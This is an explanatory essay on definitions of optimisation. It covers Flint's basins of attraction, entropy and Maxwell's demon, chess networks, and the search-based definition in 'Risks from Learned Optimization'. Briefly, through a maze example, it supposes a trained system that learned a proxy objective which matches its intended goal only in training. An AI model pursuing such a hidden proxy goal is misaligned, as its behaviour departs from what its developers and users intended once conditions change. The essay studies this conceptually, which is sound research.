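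A reply to Filan disputes this. If the player cared only about his side winning, he ought to let Shin play, so perhaps he is optimising for winning by himself, or for having fun. But the reply concedes that this explanation doesn't work well if the player doesn't know Shin is there. It gives the example of a woman who has spent her whole life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. If we judged only by results, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To identify her goal correctly, we have to know what she believes, and we can't learn that by comparing the world with her to the world without her.

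### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses the basin of attraction, an idea from the mathematics of systems that change over time, instead of trying to identify an optimiser. A basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a system reaches the same final state. *When is a 'basin of attraction' like an octopus?* (2021) gives the example of a swinging pendulum, which ends up at its lowest point wherever it starts.

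According to *The ground of optimization*, something is an optimising system if:

- it tends to evolve towards one of a set of target states;
- it does so from any starting state in a larger set, the basin; and
- it continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way.

The system has to include everything involved. To apply the definition to a diner, for instance, we would have to treat the diner, the kitchen and the lunch as one system.

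Flint's first example is a computer program that finds the square root of 2 by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The program starts with a guess, calculates the function's slope there, 4x(x² − 2), and takes a step downhill. If it starts at x = 1 and each time subtracts 0.05 times the slope, its next guesses are 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and it soon settles at 1.414. If someone then changes the guess to 1.8, the next two guesses are 1.354 and 1.399, and the program again settles at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important number while they were running.

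Not every first guess works, although Flint says it can be any number. With these steps, a first guess of −1 leads to the negative root, −1.414. A first guess of 4 leads to −7.2, then to about 65, and then to numbers ever further from zero. This fits his more general point that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer heads for its target.

His other examples include the following.

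| System | Target | Disturbance | What happens next | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ball in a valley | The ball at the bottom | Someone pushes the ball back uphill | It rolls down again | Yes |
| Moving billiard balls | One particular final arrangement | Someone shifts a ball a few inches | The balls stop in a different arrangement | No |
| A satellite | One particular orbit | Something changes its speed | It stays in a new orbit | No |
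| A growing tree | Any arrangement that forms a full-grown tree | Someone cuts off a branch | The tree keeps growing | Yes |
| A capped bottle of water | All the water inside | Someone puts a water molecule outside | The molecule does not return | No |

The tree has many target states, because its branches can divide in many ways. But these are a tiny fraction of the ways the same atoms could be arranged, most of which would be a gas. The tree can also recover from severe damage. If someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk.

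The bottle cap doesn't meet the definition because its basin is no larger than its target. Water already in the bottle stays there, but nothing brings it back if it gets out. Flint agrees that a person trying to make money is part of an optimising system, and that this system needs the person's liver. But he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the optimiser, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". Filan thinks the definition also gives the right answer about the Go player, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker. The whole system tends towards a win for the player's side, and Shin's presence makes that more likely.

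### How optimising systems differ

Flint distinguishes optimising systems partly by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can recover from and how large those disturbances can be. A ball in a valley can recover from a push, but not from a barrier halfway down the slope. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, because someone could disable the robot by cutting a wire or changing a single bit in its memory.

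Flint uses "duality" for how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but the tree is hard to divide this way because no part of it controls the rest. Its DNA isn't a separate optimiser, because each cell has its own copy and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow.

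A system is retargetable if a very small change can give it a different target that it reaches just as well. If we reverse the sign of one calculation in the robot's program, the robot might carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. We can't retarget the ball alone without reshaping the valley. The tree is in between, because giving it differently shaped leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

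We can change a thermostat's target by turning the dial or by tampering with the sensor. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the sensor reads 3 degrees too low, the heating will warm the room to 23. Tampering with the radiator is much less likely to give the system a new target. One of Flint's readers suggested that agents in general are easier to redirect by changing what they perceive than by changing the parts they act with.

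Ana is retargetable, unlike the ball. If she decides that she wants protein rather than a low price, she can compare the dishes in the same way and order the curry. Flint requires the system to be an optimising system both before and after the change, so it is not enough that a small change leads to a different result. If Ben ordered from a card, we could change one word on it and he would ask for a different dish, even if he never noticed when the kitchen got his order wrong.

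### Objections to the definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, argues in a review of *The ground of optimization* that its definition is not especially new. Flint acknowledges that his target set is what mathematicians call an attractor. Kosoy adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed system that is still in its basin will head for the target anyway. The condition is still a useful reminder of what to test.

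Kosoy's more serious objection is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore this, bacteria that spread an infection and a runaway rise in global temperature belong in the same category as an agent with a plan. Flint says that agents are only one kind of optimising system, but Kosoy thinks he doesn't explain what makes them different.

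*Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki, accepts that simple attractors are optimisers and reserves the term "agents" for the more interesting ones. *Order-theoretic optimization* says that a ball rolling downhill is optimising, even though the ball gets no satisfaction from it. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it weakens the argument that every decision process is optimisation, because if a rolling ball optimises, knowing that a decision process does too tells us very little about how it makes decisions.

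Other objections are about what it means for the target to be "smaller" than the basin. One reader pointed out that we can enlarge any basin by describing the system with extra dummy variables that reset to zero after every step. If each variable can be 0 or 1, ten of them make the basin 1,024 times larger without enlarging the target. By this measure the system has become a much more powerful optimiser, although nothing of interest has changed. The reader suggested requiring the simplest description of the system, but doubted that all observers would agree on which was simplest.

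*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that comparing the sizes of sets of states makes little sense when there are infinitely many states. Some methods of finding the square root of 2 can start from any positive number and end in a narrow range around 1.414, but both sets are infinite and, mathematically, contain equally many numbers. We could compare their lengths or probabilities instead. But a good optimiser is very likely to end up in the target, so the target won't look small if we measure it by that probability. We have to use the probability of ending up there by default, so Flint's definition needs a baseline just as Yudkowsky's does.

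The choice of target matters too. Flint says that moving billiard balls are not an optimising system because they don't return to any particular arrangement. A reader asked why the target couldn't be every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest. Flint agreed that the table is an optimising system in that sense, just as the ball in the valley is. His aim, he said, was to get away from the assumption that optimisation needs an agent to do it. (Readers raised similar questions about a metal bar whose temperature evens out, and about rising entropy in general.)

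The satellite, too, can count as optimising or not, depending on how we describe it. Slight atmospheric drag will eventually bring down a satellite in a low orbit, so it does tend towards being scorched debris on the ground. If it has rockets that correct its course, it also tends to return to its original orbit. The definition therefore gives an answer only once we have said what the system includes and what its target is. We have to specify both before we look at the result, as with optimisation power.

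The definition may also be too narrow. One reader described a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which drops that goal once anything disturbs the pieces. Its basin is the same as its target, so the definition excludes it for the same reason it excludes the bottle cap. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible is also hard to fit into the definition, because at any speed they would prefer to go faster, so they have no final target. Flint noticed the same difficulty in his example of a person making money, where there is no highest possible bank balance, only "a continuous gradient". Several readers proposed replacing the target set with a utility function.

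Defining optimisation by a utility function would include the chess guardian, but it might also include the bottle cap, since "the more water in the bottle, the better" is a utility function. The two probably differ in how many threats each can deal with. An ordinary cap stays on until someone unscrews it, while a highly intelligent cap with mechanical arms could fight that person off. On this view, robustness matters more than whether the target is smaller than the basin.

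A further objection is that the definition requires a process that takes time. We can minimise (x² − 2)² with algebra. The slope is zero at x = 0, √2 and −√2. The function equals 4 at x = 0 and 0 at x = ±√2, so the minima are at √2 and −√2. This is clearly optimisation in the narrow sense, but the procedure has no guess that gradually improves, and if someone changes a number halfway through, nothing in the procedure corrects the error. Flint found the case fascinating, but asked why involving time should count against a definition.

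### Which decision processes pass

To apply both proposals to the four diners, suppose that the three dishes are equally likely by default and that we fix each ranking before lunch.

| Diner | Ranking | Optimisation power | Does the system recover from disturbances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheapest first | 1.58 bits | Yes, if the prices change she finds the new cheapest dish |
| Ben | Soup first | 1.58 bits | Only if he sends back the wrong dish |
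| Chloe | Most protein first | 0 bits | No, she gets soup whatever she orders |
| Dev | Cheapest first | 0.72 bits on average | No, his lunch depends on the die |

Ana passes Flint's test. We cannot tell whether Ben does from his record of ordering soup every day. If he eats whatever the kitchen gives him, his habit makes soup likely but does not correct the kitchen's mistakes. If he insists on soup, he and the canteen form an optimising system, even though he never compares the dishes.

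Dev fails if the target is any particular dish, but he passes if the target is that he has eaten something, because he can throw the die again when a dish runs out. His 0.72 bits are not evidence of optimisation, since choosing lunch at random gives exactly that score on average.

Chloe fails although she chose more carefully than Ben or Dev. In a well-stocked canteen she would get her curry and score 1.58 bits, and if the curry ran out she would switch to the sandwich. She would decide in the same way, but she would now be part of an optimising system. On Flint's definition, then, we cannot tell from a decision process alone whether it belongs to an optimising system, and some decision processes do not.

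## Is the drift towards disorder a kind of optimisation?

Chloe's order had no effect on what she was served, because the kitchen served her soup whatever she chose. In physics, by contrast, many systems move reliably towards a particular state without anyone choosing anything. Hot soup cools to the temperature of the room, and it never heats up again by making the room colder. If reliable movement towards a state is enough for optimisation, then a diner who leaves her soup on the table is optimising for it to reach room temperature, and nobody could stop optimising even by doing nothing.

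### The second law of thermodynamics

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system (one that exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings) tends to rise until it reaches a maximum, at equilibrium. Entropy measures how many detailed arrangements fit a general description of a system, so we can see why the law holds by counting them.

Suppose 100 coins all show heads, and someone repeatedly picks one at random and tosses it. When 90 coins show heads, the chance of picking one of them and getting tails is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, while the chance of picking one of the ten tails and getting heads is only 5%. The number of heads is therefore nine times as likely to fall as to rise. Once 50 coins show heads, both chances are 25%. Starting from 100 heads, the average number of heads is about 68 after 100 tosses and between 52 and 53 after 300.

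| General description | Arrangements that fit it | Entropy (base-two logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 1 | 0 bits |
| 90 heads | about 17 trillion | 44 bits |
| 50 heads | about 10²⁹ | 96 bits |

The coins drift towards an even split although no toss favours it. Each toss can change the arrangement, and nearly all the possible arrangements have roughly as many heads as tails. All 100 coins could show heads again, but on average this happens once in 2¹⁰⁰ tosses, which would take about 40 billion trillion years at one toss a second.

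A gas spreads through a box for the same reason. If all the molecules start in the left half, random motion soon leaves about half of them on each side, because far more arrangements are split roughly evenly than have every molecule on the left. A real gas has vastly more than 100 molecules, so nobody ever sees it all return to one half.

### How large is the target?

Flint considered whether the whole universe is an optimising system with equilibrium as its target. His definition requires the target to be smaller than the basin. But a random arrangement of all the matter in the universe would almost certainly be close to a uniform gas. Only very unusual arrangements, such as those with stars and galaxies, lie outside the target. Flint concluded that the universe is not an optimising system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

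We can use the coins to quantify his answer. Optimisation power, measured in bits, is the improbability of doing at least as well by chance. About 96.5% of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements have between 40 and 60 heads, so reaching that range has an optimisation power of about 0.05 bits. Turning every coin to heads has an optimisation power of 100 bits, because only one arrangement is all heads.

The contrast is even greater with more coins: with 10,000, fewer than one arrangement in 10⁸⁰ falls outside the range from 40% to 60% heads. Reliability alone is therefore a poor sign of optimisation, because as a system grows, its drift towards equilibrium becomes more reliable while the optimisation power of getting there falls towards zero.

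One of Flint's readers drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a system must be a strong optimiser if it gets nearly everything in its basin into its target. But in this case nearly all the arrangements were in the target to begin with, so it is not impressive that they end up there.

As with Dev's die, a defender of the broad claim can still choose a baseline that makes the drift count as optimisation. If the baseline is a set of coins that start as all heads and are never touched, a few thousand tosses raise the chance of seeing between 40 and 60 heads from zero to about 96.5%. By that standard, anything that happens would count as optimisation.

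### The metal bar and the mushroom

The coin calculation treats every detailed arrangement as a separate state, but we usually describe things more coarsely. Another reader asked Flint about a metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other. According to *Clausius’ theorem and the Second law in the process of isoenergetic thermalization* (2023), heat in such a body flows from the warmer parts to the cooler ones until the temperature is the same throughout. If we describe the bar by its temperatures, the uniform state looks like a small target inside a very large basin.

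To see how small, we can divide the bar into ten segments and give each one a whole number of degrees from 0 to 99. There are 10²⁰ ways of doing this, and all the segments have the same temperature in only 100 of them. If we treat all 10²⁰ ways as equally likely, reaching a uniform temperature scores about 60 bits.

Describing the coins more coarsely has a similar effect. There are 101 possible numbers of heads, and 21 of them are between 40 and 60. If we count each number once, the drift scores about 2.3 bits instead of 0.05.

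The reader preferred coarse descriptions because they match what we care about, and concluded that the universe is an extremely powerful optimiser that takes almost for ever to reach its target. But the 101 possible numbers of heads are not equally likely to begin with, since a random arrangement of the coins is about 10²⁹ times as likely to have 50 heads as 100. If we weight each number of heads by how many arrangements produce it, the score goes back to 0.05 bits. The bar loses its 60 bits too, because almost every way of sharing the energy among its atoms gives a nearly uniform temperature.

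This weighting is a problem for Flint's own examples. A reader described a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil, air and spores. The fungus releases heat and gas as it breaks down nutrients, and the total entropy in the box rises. More arrangements therefore match "a grown mushroom, spent soil and warm air" than matched the original contents. If we count all of them, the target is larger than the set of starting states, and the mushroom fails the definition. The reader concluded that no sealed physical system could meet it.

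The same is true of the ball in the valley. Friction turns the ball's energy into heat, which can spread among the atoms of the valley in an enormous number of ways. The ball passes Flint's test if we describe it only by its position, but then the metal bar should pass as well. Both the ball and the bar fail the test if we count every arrangement of the atoms.

Flint had noticed a related difficulty. Anything in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, so none of his systems stays at its target for ever. He suggested assuming an outside source of power, or judging a system only up to a certain time. A reply to the mushroom objection developed the first suggestion by adding somewhere outside the system for entropy to go. A system that shrinks its set of possible states by a factor of 2ˣ, which is x bits of optimisation, would have to expel at least x bits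 of entropy. This seems to be the best repair, but it gives up part of Flint's original idea of looking at a closed system containing everything involved.

### Where to draw the boundary

Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that goals appear only when we leave something out of our description of a system. When an agent pursues a goal, many possible starting states lead to a few final ones. A football might start anywhere in the stadium and still end up in the net, so the entropy of its position falls. Samengo also argues the converse, that whenever the entropy of a system falls, we can treat the narrow set of final states as its goal. We do have to check that the starting states vary, because one trip from one place to another doesn't show that a car is self-driving.

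But the basic laws of physics are reversible, which means that a complete description of the present fixes the past as well as the future, so two different starting states of the universe can never lead to exactly the same final state. If the football ends up in the net from anywhere on the pitch, the information about where it started must have passed into something else, such as the players' memories or the heat they gave off.

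Samengo's main example is a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A box of gas has two chambers with a door between them, and a "demon" opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. Eventually all the gas is on the left. If we record only which side each of 100 molecules is on, the gas starts with 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements and ends with one, so its entropy falls by 100 bits. But the demon's memory, which was blank at the start, now holds 100 bits about where the molecules began.

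If we count only the gas, entropy has fallen, and Samengo thinks it is fairly accurate to say that the gas "wants" to shrink. If we also count the demon and its memory, entropy has stayed the same and there is no goal. She thinks the goals of agents in general depend on where we draw the boundary in this way. A plant seems to grow because we count the part that comes up in spring as the plant and leave out the dead matter that falls in autumn.

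Her argument also helps with another objection to Flint's treatment of the bottle cap. A reader imagined a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually end up in the bottle, so the bottle would become an optimising system. Such a cap would do what the demon does, and it would need some way to get rid of the information about where each molecule had been. A simple flap would not work, because a flap light enough for one molecule to push open would also shake with its own heat and let molecules out as often as in.

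Samengo's test is very easy to pass. A bowl of soup loses entropy as it cools, because its molecules have less energy to share and so fewer ways of sharing it. The room gains more entropy than the soup loses, but if we consider only the bowl, we can say that the soup has the goal of reaching room temperature. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough for an observer to ascribe a goal, but adds that observers do so only when it helps them predict things with little effort. If Maxwell's demon worked only on some days, saying that the gas has the goal of shrinking would be a poor guide to the other days, and we would do better to include the demon in our description. We can predict how the soup will cool well enough without giving it a goal.

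Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, agrees that reversible physics prevents any process from squeezing the whole world into fewer states, so an agent can only lower the entropy of a part of it. The agent can release heat into its surroundings, store the part's starting state in its memory, as the demon does, or use information it already has. Suppose an agent has a list showing how all 100 coins lie. The coins and the list together have only 100 bits of entropy, because the list determines how the coins lie. If the agent turns over every coin marked as tails, the coins have no entropy left and the list still has 100 bits, so the total has not changed.

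But Daniel C thinks entropy should not depend on what an observer believes. A demon that has filled 60 of the 100 bits in its memory can sort 40 more molecules, whatever anyone else thinks. The proposed solution is to define the entropy of a state as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. "Print heads 100 times" is a short program, while most arrangements of the coins need a program about as long as a list of the results. This would make entropy much more objective, but Samengo's point about boundaries would still apply, because we would have to decide how finely to describe a system and whether the demon is part of it.

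### Water running downhill

People on LessWrong have also argued about whether water running downhill is an optimisation process. One commenter, who thought that it was and that the whole world is one too, said that the water maximises entropy. The basic laws of physics would allow water to flow uphill just as easily. It flows down for a statistical reason, as the coins do when they drift towards an even split.

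The first critic answered that a quantity can keep increasing without anything optimising it. A country's economic output might rise every year, but this does not prove the country is maximising output. In the critic's view, the commenter had watched what happened and then chosen an objective to fit it.

A second critic thought this argument would rule out too much, since biologists also infer which organisms are fit by watching which ones reproduce, and economists infer preferences from choices. This critic objected instead that water is not retargetable. If we change an animal's environment, natural selection takes the population in a new direction, and if we change a person's tastes, the same reasoning leads them to different choices. It is much harder to imagine changing what counts as "downhill". But the critic was open to counting it as optimisation when iron balls roll on a table with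 movable magnets underneath, because someone could adjust where the balls end up.

The defender replied that water can find the low points of any landscape we build for it, and that standard definitions of optimisation do not mention retargetability. The second point is correct, at least for the mathematical definition. But rebuilding a landscape, as the first point requires, is not a small change that leaves the rest of the system as it was.

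Some machines are better evidence for the defender's case than water is. *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization* (Vadlamani, Xiao and Yablonovitch, 2020) describes devices that solve mathematical problems by settling into a state that wastes little power. The simplest example is an electric current that splits between two resistors. If the current is 3 amps and the resistors are 1 ohm and 2 ohms, 2 amps flow through the first and 1 amp through the second, which wastes 6 watts as heat. An even split would waste 6.75 watts, and sending all the current through the first resistor would waste 9.

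The devices are built to solve a harder problem, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a large number of magnets that can each point up or down and that push or pull on one another. Engineers build a network of electrical or optical oscillators in which each arrangement of the magnets corresponds to a pattern of oscillation, and they choose the connections so that low-energy arrangements waste little power. The network then tends to settle into a good solution, although it can get stuck in one that is only better than similar ones. To set a new problem, the engineers change only the connections.

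These machines are a good reason to accept that a physical process can optimise without a mind and without comparing options one by one, but they do not show that drifting towards equilibrium is enough. Vadlamani and colleagues explain that without a power supply, all the currents and voltages would fall to zero, which would waste the least power possible but solve nothing. They also point out that a solver has to finish with fewer possible states than it started with, and that this takes energy. The machine finds an answer because engineers have kept it away from equilibrium and built the problem into its connections.

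The defender eventually said that the second law was not enough by itself, and turned to a more ambitious principle, that systems produce entropy as fast as their constraints allow. Critics replied that grazing animals eat plants that would otherwise have been using sunlight, and that the principle could not predict whether a civilisation would use up its resources quickly or save them. Moreover, the resistors above produce as little entropy as possible for a fixed current, so we cannot tell from "nature optimises entropy production" whether to expect a maximum or a minimum until we know the constraints.

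### An agent that wants disorder

We can see what the drift lacks by comparing it with an agent that wants as much entropy as possible. Suppose a partition keeps 100 gas molecules in the left half of a box. Without it, each molecule could be on either side, and the entropy would rise by 100 bits. The gas will stay on the left as long as the partition holds, but the agent will pull the partition out. If the partition is stuck, the agent might make a saw, even though that means first arranging some materials in a more orderly way. If someone puts the partition back, the agent will remove it again.

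In a box with no partition, the gas would spread out whether or not the agent was there, so we could not detect the agent's goal from the result. The agent's presence would change the result only if something blocked the gas. We could also change the agent's goal by persuading it to prefer compressed gas, but the gas has no preference to change.

The comparison works for people too. Suppose Farah leaves her soup on the table because she has forgotten about it, while Greg leaves his because he likes it cold. Both bowls cool at the same rate. If the canteen puts insulating lids on them, Greg takes his off and Farah does not. Greg is steering his soup towards a lower temperature, even though he rarely has to do anything. Farah is not steering hers, and the rise in entropy while she sits there does not mean she is optimising for it.

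This matters for the argument that nobody can avoid optimising. Farah's soup would have cooled just as much if she had gone home, so compared with a world without her, she has made nothing more likely. If the baseline is her usual hot lunch, her forgetfulness has made cold soup more likely, but that gives us no reason to expect her to touch the lid.

A person can pursue a goal by doing nothing. Someone who wants a wild garden may leave it alone for years and act only when a neighbour tries to mow it. To find out whether a person is merely letting things run down, we have to ask what they would do if something stopped the decline.

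Unlike her soup, Farah's body does not run down. As Samengo explains, animal cells take in order as glucose and oxygen, and get rid of disorder as carbon dioxide, water and heat. This lets her body stay at about 37 degrees in a cooler room, shivering or sweating if the room changes. She decides none of this, so even if she stopped steering the world through her decisions, her body would go on regulating its temperature for as long as it had fuel.

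## Must an optimiser search for the best option?

Farah's body doesn't compare 37 degrees with 36 or 38 before she starts to shiver. On the steering reading, it may still be optimising, because it keeps returning to the same temperature. On the search reading, it is not, because a system optimises only if it compares options internally, regardless of the pattern in its results.

This narrower reading is used today largely because of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about neural networks, which a training process adjusts to do well by some measure, and its definition of an optimiser requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective function. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, so two systems can respond in the same way to every input although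 only one of them is an optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish a thing's purpose from its goal. The bottle cap has a purpose, because its designer searched for a shape that would hold water in, but it has no goal, because it runs no search itself.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the example of a maze to show why it matters how a system works internally. Suppose a training process rewards a system for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. A system that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will behave identically in training, so nobody could tell from the training runs which objective the system had. The two will behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and something else is red.

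The mathematician Jobst Heitzig, who works on AI agents that do not maximise, draws a similar distinction. Someone maximising a function starts with the function and learns where its maximum is only after searching, whereas an observer explaining behaviour starts with the behaviour and writes a function to fit it. Any deterministic program gives the same outputs as some maximiser, but Heitzig insists that this does not make the program a maximiser. Similarly, a pupil who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 gives the same answer as one who adds up eight sevens, but does so without adding.

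### Two chess players

Suppose two chess players, Hana and Ivo, always make the same move in the same position. Hana considers her legal moves, works out how her opponent could reply, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best one. Ivo finds the position in an enormous table and plays the move printed beside it. Only Hana optimises in the narrow sense. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* explicitly excludes systems like Ivo, stating that a model that learns the right output for each input separately can never be an optimiser.

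Ivo looks through his table for the entry that matches the board, not the one that scores best. He would do exactly the same if the table listed the worst moves.

The difference matters when the task changes. If a tournament's rules change so that the first player to lose all their pieces wins, Hana can change how she scores positions and search again, but Ivo has to wait for someone to print a new table.

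*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* asks whether we could tell such players apart without changing the task. We can't do it from their moves alone, because a table can reproduce any finite record of behaviour. But a table has to store something for every position it covers, while a program that works out its moves stays the same length however many positions it faces. By the essay's method, a table covering a billion different positions needs at least 31 billion bits, or nearly 4 gigabytes. If a smaller program gives the right move in all of them, it is not just a table. (It need not be a search either, since there are other ways of working out an answer.)

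One reader saw little reason to care whether a program uses a table, since two programs that give the same outputs are interchangeable in practice. The author replied that a finite table is useless for inputs it doesn't contain, and that people and language models face far more possible inputs than they could store. The reader accepted this but thought the choice of method usually matters more than whether a program uses a table, and added that almost all real programs combine tables with other methods.

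### When the search came first

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. If each position has only one best move, the chance of filling in just 20 entries of Ivo's table correctly by picking moves at random is about 1 in 10²⁹. A table full of good moves is therefore very strong evidence that some earlier process found them. If that process was a search, the optimising happened when someone made the table, and Ivo is using the results.

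Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* has names for the two arrangements. A direct optimiser chooses by assessing the options in front of it, while an amortised one has learned a mapping from problems to solutions. ("Amortised" is an accountant's word for spreading a cost over many uses.)

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when search works better than ready-made responses. Suppose a training process can supply 1,000 bits of optimisation power, and N situations each need a different response. If it puts all the bits into ready-made responses, each situation gets 1,000 ÷ N bits. If it instead uses 200 bits to build a searcher that adds 10 bits of its own in every situation, each situation gets 800 ÷ N + 10 bits.

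| Number of situations | Ready-made responses only | With a searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 90 bits |
| 20 | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| 100 | 10 bits | 18 bits |

The numbers here are invented, but the pattern follows from the model. As the number of situations grows, searching on the spot becomes better than searching in advance. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which has to spread its optimisation power over a very wide range of situations. The responses it tunes directly, such as those of plants, therefore have to be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can behave in much more complex ways because they do some optimising themselves, using information from their immediate surroundings.

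*Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between behaviour that results from selection and behaviour guided by prediction, warns that we may underrate how much computation went into something because the search is over and we can't see it happening. A tradition may be useful even if nobody who follows it can explain why, so the essay recommends estimating how much selection has shaped a tradition before abandoning it. People can also make the opposite mistake and see a plan where there was only selection, as when those who find that housing or dating works against them conclude that somebody designed it that way.

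These earlier searches don't show that every decision process is optimisation. There was optimisation behind Ivo's choice, but it was part of somebody else's decision, not his. And not every habit begins with a search. Ben may have compared all three dishes years ago, or he may have copied whoever was ahead of him in the queue.

### What chess networks do

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess player close to Ivo, but without a table. The researchers took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through future moves, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The estimates, about 15 billion in all, would have taken a single computer 24 years. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict them. Playing without searching through future moves, the network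 reached an online rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorised its moves, because almost every new game reaches positions that were not in the training data.

Even this player arguably searches. The network predicts the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. It therefore searches about 30 options using an explicit score, although it looks only one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, and these are more like Ivo.

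In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network could play chess well only by learning to do something like a tree search internally. Grandmaster play without a built-in search does not settle whether they were right, because a network might learn to look ahead without being programmed to. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of learned look-ahead in a different network, Leela Chess Zero, which processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and appears to consider several lines of play.

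But a network may find the best move internally and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move Leela's network would favour at each stage of its calculation. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network favoured the winning move partway through but a different move by the end. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the later stages favoured safe play, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it played the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

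Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system with an internal search would pursue a coherent objective, but admitted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for pursuing one. Leela's forgotten solutions are a good reason to doubt that search is sufficient.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition. Demski thinks the definition covers only selection, where a process can try many candidates and keep the best. It leaves out control, where a process can follow only one path and each step affects which steps are possible later.

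Two cooks want to get the salt right in a soup. One makes ten small pots with different amounts of salt, tastes them all and serves the best. This is selection, and it does not matter how bad the other nine are. The other cook has one large pot and adds a little salt at a time, tasting as he goes. This is control, and if he adds too much he can't take it out.

| Process | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
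| Guess-and-check search | Selection | It can test many candidates and throw away the bad ones |
| Guided missile | Control | It flies one path, and every turn limits the next |
| Plant | Control | It grows only once, adjusting to light and water along the way |
| Natural selection | Selection | Many variants exist, and some leave more descendants than others |
| Chess program | Both | It plays each real move once, after testing many moves in its model of the game |

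Demski thinks the missile probably steers by fixed formulas, though it may also have a simple model of where its target is. If so, it effectively pursues an explicit objective but does not search, so it isn't an optimiser by the 2019 definition.

The two kinds of process often depend on each other. Natural selection produced the plant, and engineers often search through many designs for a controller before building one. A clever search also involves choosing which candidate to test next, and since every test takes time, that choice is itself a control problem.

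Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, and none quite worked. One was to define selection as getting a perfect score for every candidate. But a chess program performs selection even though it can only estimate how good a move is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another was to require that trying one option leave the others unchanged. A diner who tries a different dish each day to find her favourite meets this condition, but she still has to eat every bad lunch, and Demski counts such cases as control because every trial matters. The most promising proposal was that only the final result matters in selection. Natural selection is a counterexample, since it has no final result and its candidates live and die along the way.

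Demski was still somewhat confused at the end, and suspected that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process. We can study how well the chess program's search finds high-scoring moves in its own model, or how well the program does against a real opponent. We have to look inside the process to study selection, but we can study control from its effects alone. This explains part of the disagreement over whether an optimiser has to search.

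### Problems with the narrow view

The narrow view leaves out some very effective ways of steering the world. A plant adjusts to its surroundings in complicated ways and can survive great damage, but according to Hubinger and colleagues it only carries out responses that evolution selected in advance. They can accept that plants steer and use another word for it. The choice of word matters more when people worry about what a powerful system will do. Demski points out that a system could push hard towards a bad outcome without planning to, and someone who checked only for internal search would miss it.

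The definition also has trouble with mathematics. Suppose a canteen sells 100 − 10p lunches a day when the price is p pounds. Its daily takings are p(100 − 10p), which we can rewrite as

250 − 10(p − 5)²

The part after the minus sign is never negative, and it is zero when p is 5, so the best price is £5. A manager who calculated the takings at every price from £1 to £9 would get the same answer. Surely both methods optimise the price, but the algebra does not compare any candidates. (When we minimised (x² − 2)² by algebra, there were still three points to compare.)

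The training of neural networks is also hard to classify. The usual method, gradient descent, keeps a single version of the network and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces its errors, much as Flint's program moved its guess towards the square root of 2. Hubinger and colleagues count this as a search through possible networks. A reader of *Optimisation* objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that each step can be seen as a choice among all the small changes the method could have made, but this makes "search" nearly as broad a term as "optimisation".

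A better version of the narrow view would replace the search requirement with a requirement that the objective determine the answer. If the canteen decides to maximise profit instead of takings, the algebra will give a different price. A different objective would also change the result of Hana's search, and the course that a missile calculates from the position of its target. Ivo would still not qualify, because his table gives the same moves whatever he wants to achieve. This version would explain why algebra is optimisation and a habit is not.

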